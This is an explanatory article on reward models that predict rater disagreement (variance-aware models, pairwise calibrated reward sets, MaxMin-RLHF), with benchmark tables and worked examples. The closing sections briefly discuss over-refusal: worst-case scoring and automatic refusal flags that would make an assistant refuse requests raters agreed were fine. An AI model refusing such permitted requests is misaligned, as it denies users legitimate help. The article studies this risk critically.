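Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a variance σ². Together these describe a bell curve of the scores that different raters would give. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

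P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A large variance pulls the prediction towards 50% even when the means are far apart.

The version in *Diverging Preferences* also uses how strongly raters preferred a response. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's two scores as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The table shows the verdicts the model would predict if A's mean were 0.2 above B's and the differences between raters' two scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 or 2.5.

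| Verdict | Standard deviation 0.3 | Standard deviation 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0% | 30% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 15% |
| Tie | 83% | 16% |
| B slightly better | 1% | 14% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 25% |

Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted verdicts match the real ones as closely as possible. It also accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. To find pairs that divided raters, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the two responses' standard deviations from the gap between their means, and treated the pairs with the lowest results as the most divisive.

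| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, every rating | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted share for each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

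Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the response a rater chose, counting every rater. The improved model was as accurate as the ordinary one and better at finding pairs that divided raters. The original training, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, produced much lower accuracy.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still a weak signal. Suppose 110 of 1,000 pairs are strongly divided, about MultiPref's rate, and raters agree on the rest. If the detector's scores for the two kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the agreed pairs would catch about 19% of the divided ones. It would flag 110 pairs in total, about 21 of them divided, compared with about 12 in a random sample of the same size.

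*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that plain comparisons can't determine the scale of the learned means and variances, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The thresholds for ties and slight preferences in *Diverging Preferences* avoid this problem because the same multiplication would leave almost no ties. Fang and colleagues instead add a rough quality label for each response, such as bad, normal or good. If 90% of judgements put a response above "bad" and 30% put it at "good", there are two equations for the mean and standard deviation. With the cut-offs at 0 and 1, the mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation 0.55.

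They tested this on four datasets with split ratings, but the quality labels came from another reward model or from AI judges. With the other reward model's labels, training on MultiPref gave 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary model trained on shares and 75.9% for one trained on majority labels. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge, because the ordinary models weren't trained on its labels. On a second benchmark, the MultiPref versions trained with AI judges' labels were slightly less accurate (56.3% and 58.2%) than the ordinary model (59.3%).

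A single bell curve can't represent two groups of raters with opposing views. If half the raters would give a response 1 and half would give it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score nobody would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses a model that can predict score distributions with several peaks, and found that it did so more often on examples where human raters disagreed more.

### Scoring by the least favourable judgements

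Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the predicted spread to make a reward model more careful. They trained one model on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The hidden context was which question the raters had answered. Provocative prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels, so at first the model could infer the question from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the other question.

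They then tested the reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the ordinary combined model.

Predicting a spread did not help by itself. When the two spread-predicting models ranked responses by mean score, they preferred the harmful response 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Ranking each response by the score that only 1% of predicted judgements would fall below cut these rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Suppose a harmful response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and the safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response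 has the higher mean, but its 1% score is −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the safe one. With this rule, accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell by two points for the first model and didn't change for the second.

The researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train an assistant with them. The conflict was between two labelling questions, both partly answered by GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect when people answering the same question disagree about values. Ranking by the lowest judgements is also a value choice, because it lets the strongest objectors decide. That is sensible for dangerous requests but would make the assistant too cautious about anything controversial.

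### Several reward functions in proportion

A developer can also train several models that disagree with each other, instead of giving one model a wider range of scores. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of reward functions as pairwise calibrated if it reproduces the raters' split on every pair of responses. Two functions are enough for the sedative question. One, with a weight of 0.6, ranks the full answer first, then the cautious answer, then the refusal. The other, with a weight of 0.4, ranks the cautious answer first, then the refusal, then the full answer. Together they prefer the full answer to each of the others 60% of the time and the cautious answer to the refusal 100% of the time, a pattern that a single score per response cannot reproduce.

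The method needs several ratings of each pair but no rater codes, so it also works for datasets that have published only shares. Training goes in rounds:

1. The developer trains a first reward model to match the share of raters who preferred each response.
2. It subtracts the model's predictions from the shares, which leaves the part of the split not yet explained.
3. It trains a second model on what is left, adds it to the set, and recalculates the weights.
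4. It repeats the last two steps until the predictions for new prompts stop improving.

Without rater codes, the reward functions needn't correspond to any real group of people, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise splits. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50 to 50. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, although B is nobody's favourite in the first case and the favourite of half the raters in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim only to match the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair.

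*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* tests its method on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit summaries, all rated by people, and on PersonalLLM, which was rated by models. It reports that two to four reward models predicted how raters split better than any single fixed ranking could, and that the gains tapered off after about six. A fixed ranking is a weak baseline, because it has to predict 100% or 0% even when raters split 60/40. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict 60%, although an assistant trained on it will still lean towards the same response every time.

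Instead of training assistants with the reward models, the researchers had each model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The models ranked the responses differently, but this doesn't show that each model represents a view that some raters hold.

Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use the assistants such a set would produce: show several answers or merge them into one, let the user choose an assistant, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Random choice suits story-writing better than safety. If 40% of draws led to a refusal, a user who asked five times would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one answer. They accept that for highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

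They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration, which is useful when one of them favours helping with a crime. But a function counts as extreme if it often disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, so this could also remove the view of a small, consistent minority.

### Training for the worst-off group

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the assistant learns to do as well as possible for whichever group of raters it currently serves worst. The developer needs a code identifying each rater, many comparisons from each person and a guess at the number of groups, but doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The developer starts with one reward model per group, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until nobody changes group. Then, at each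 step of training the assistant, the developer finds the group whose reward model gives the lowest score and trains the assistant to raise that score.

For the sedative question, suppose the 60% group would score the full answer at 10, the cautious one at 6 and the refusal at 0, and the 40% group would score them at 0, 10 and 5. The worst-off group gets 0 from the full answer, 6 from the cautious answer and 0 from the refusal, so the cautious answer wins. The result would be the same if the groups were 99% and 1%, because group size doesn't affect it. This protects small minorities but also gives a tiny group with an extreme view as much influence as everyone else.

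The example with invented scores also assumes that both groups' scores share a common scale. Adding ten to every score in one group's reward model fits that group's comparisons equally well but makes the group look much better off. The developer therefore has to decide how to align the scales before identifying the worst-off group, and the comparisons can't determine which alignment is right.

All the raters in the experiments were simulated. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the small model GPT-2 to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier played the 80% majority, which wanted positive reviews, and a rule that preferred shorter text played the minority. An assistant trained on a single reward model wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin assistant wrote positive, short ones. A review can easily be both positive and short, so this experiment doesn't test what happens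 when satisfying one group means disappointing the other.

In the second experiment, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different preferences, and the grouping method put every rater in the correct group after four rounds. A single reward model predicted both groups' choices about equally well when the groups were the same size (67% and 70%). When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller. The researchers then trained Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers by each group's standards with those the model gave before this training.

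| Simulated groups | MaxMin: first group | MaxMin: second group | Single reward, 10 to 1: larger group | Single reward, 10 to 1: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5% | 60.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5% | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 45.0% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that the trained version won. With only 50 test prompts, the margin of error is about 14 points, but the smaller group gained at least 10 points in all three cases and the larger group's results did not fall. GPT-4 was both the rater and the judge, and the groups it simulated were far more consistent than real raters, who often contradict their own earlier choices and would be harder to sort into groups.

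### What to do with a detected split

Once a developer knows that a request divides people, it can have the assistant ask the user, offer several answers or follow a fixed policy. The best choice depends on why raters disagreed.

Having the chatbot ask the user a clarifying question works when raters disagree because they assumed different things about the user. Someone who has just started taking a sedative needs different advice from someone who has taken it for years, so asking how long the user has taken it might bring the raters closer together. It won't help when raters agree about the facts and still disagree about what a chatbot should do.

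Offering several answers suits differences of taste, such as whether an explanation should be short or long, but not disputes about harm. If an assistant shows the disputed answer beside a refusal, the user still gets that answer.

For most disputes about harm, the remaining option is to set a policy. *Diverging Preferences* gives the example of a model that refuses whenever any user thinks it should. The developer can then relabel the disputed pairs to match the policy. Removing those pairs from the training data is easier, but the assistant's answers to such requests will then depend on what it learned from other pairs.

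The way a developer asks for ratings can also produce disagreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 items from Anthropic's data twice, once by scoring each response and once by choosing between two. The same two people judged each item both times, and overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the sets of strongly disputed items had an overlap score of only 0.25 out of 1. Part of this mismatch is probably chance, because two raters per item are too few to identify disputed items reliably. Even so, a developer should confirm a split with more raters, and preferably a second question format, before basing a policy on it.

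Reward models that predict disagreement can help people choose which items to check. In *Diverging Preferences*, the researchers used one to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 it scored as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and in another eight the request was too vague. The researchers didn't read a random sample for comparison, so it isn't clear how much better this was than picking prompts at random. But a person can read 50 prompts in an afternoon, and a wrongly flagged prompt wastes only a few minutes. If the same reward model were used to decide automatically when the assistant should refuse, each wrong flag would deny a user an answer that raters had agreed was fine.
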